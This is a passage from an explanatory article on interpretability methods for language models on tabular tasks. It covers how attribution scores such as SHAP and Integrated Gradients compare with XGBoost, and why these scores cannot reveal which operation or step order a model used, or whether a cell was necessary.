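On the income task, the language model's ranking of fields correlated at about 0.65 with XGBoost's. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more weight to numerical fields such as hours worked. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the language model relies more on the meaning of words. That is plausible, but they used a different attribution method for each model, which may account for some of the difference. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (Al Ahbabi, Ravaut and Elfadel, 2025) makes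 a similar comparison for loan defaults, using language models with no training on the task. Such comparisons can reveal differences between models, but agreement with a conventional model such as XGBoost does not show that an explanation of a language model is faithful.

TabSHAP's way of removing fields could also work for questions about larger tables if each row were a JSON record that repeats the column names. Deleting `"Opened": 2015` from Belmont's record would leave every other value correctly labelled. But a larger table would have far more possible combinations of fields than a row with 14 fields, and nobody has tested how well the method works at that size.

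### Operations, order and necessary cells

Even perfectly accurate scores can't show which operation a model applied. Suppose two cells both contain 2 and the output is 4. One model adds the cells and another multiplies them. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each cell a score of 2 in either model. One more run with one of the cells changed to 3 would distinguish the models, because the first would return 5 and the second would return 6.

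The order of the steps can be even harder to find. A model can calculate the growth from 50 to 60 as (60 − 50) / 50 or as 60 / 50 − 1. Both give 0.2, and the two formulas agree for any nonzero starting value. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values depend only on how the output varies with the input, so they must give the same scores for both. Changing the table can't distinguish them either. Researchers would have to look inside the model, for example by patching its internal state at different layers. The model's written reasoning is at most a clue.

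A high score also doesn't mean the model needed the cell, since another cell may contain the same fact. To find out whether the model needed the fact, one has to remove both cells at once and see whether the answer changes.
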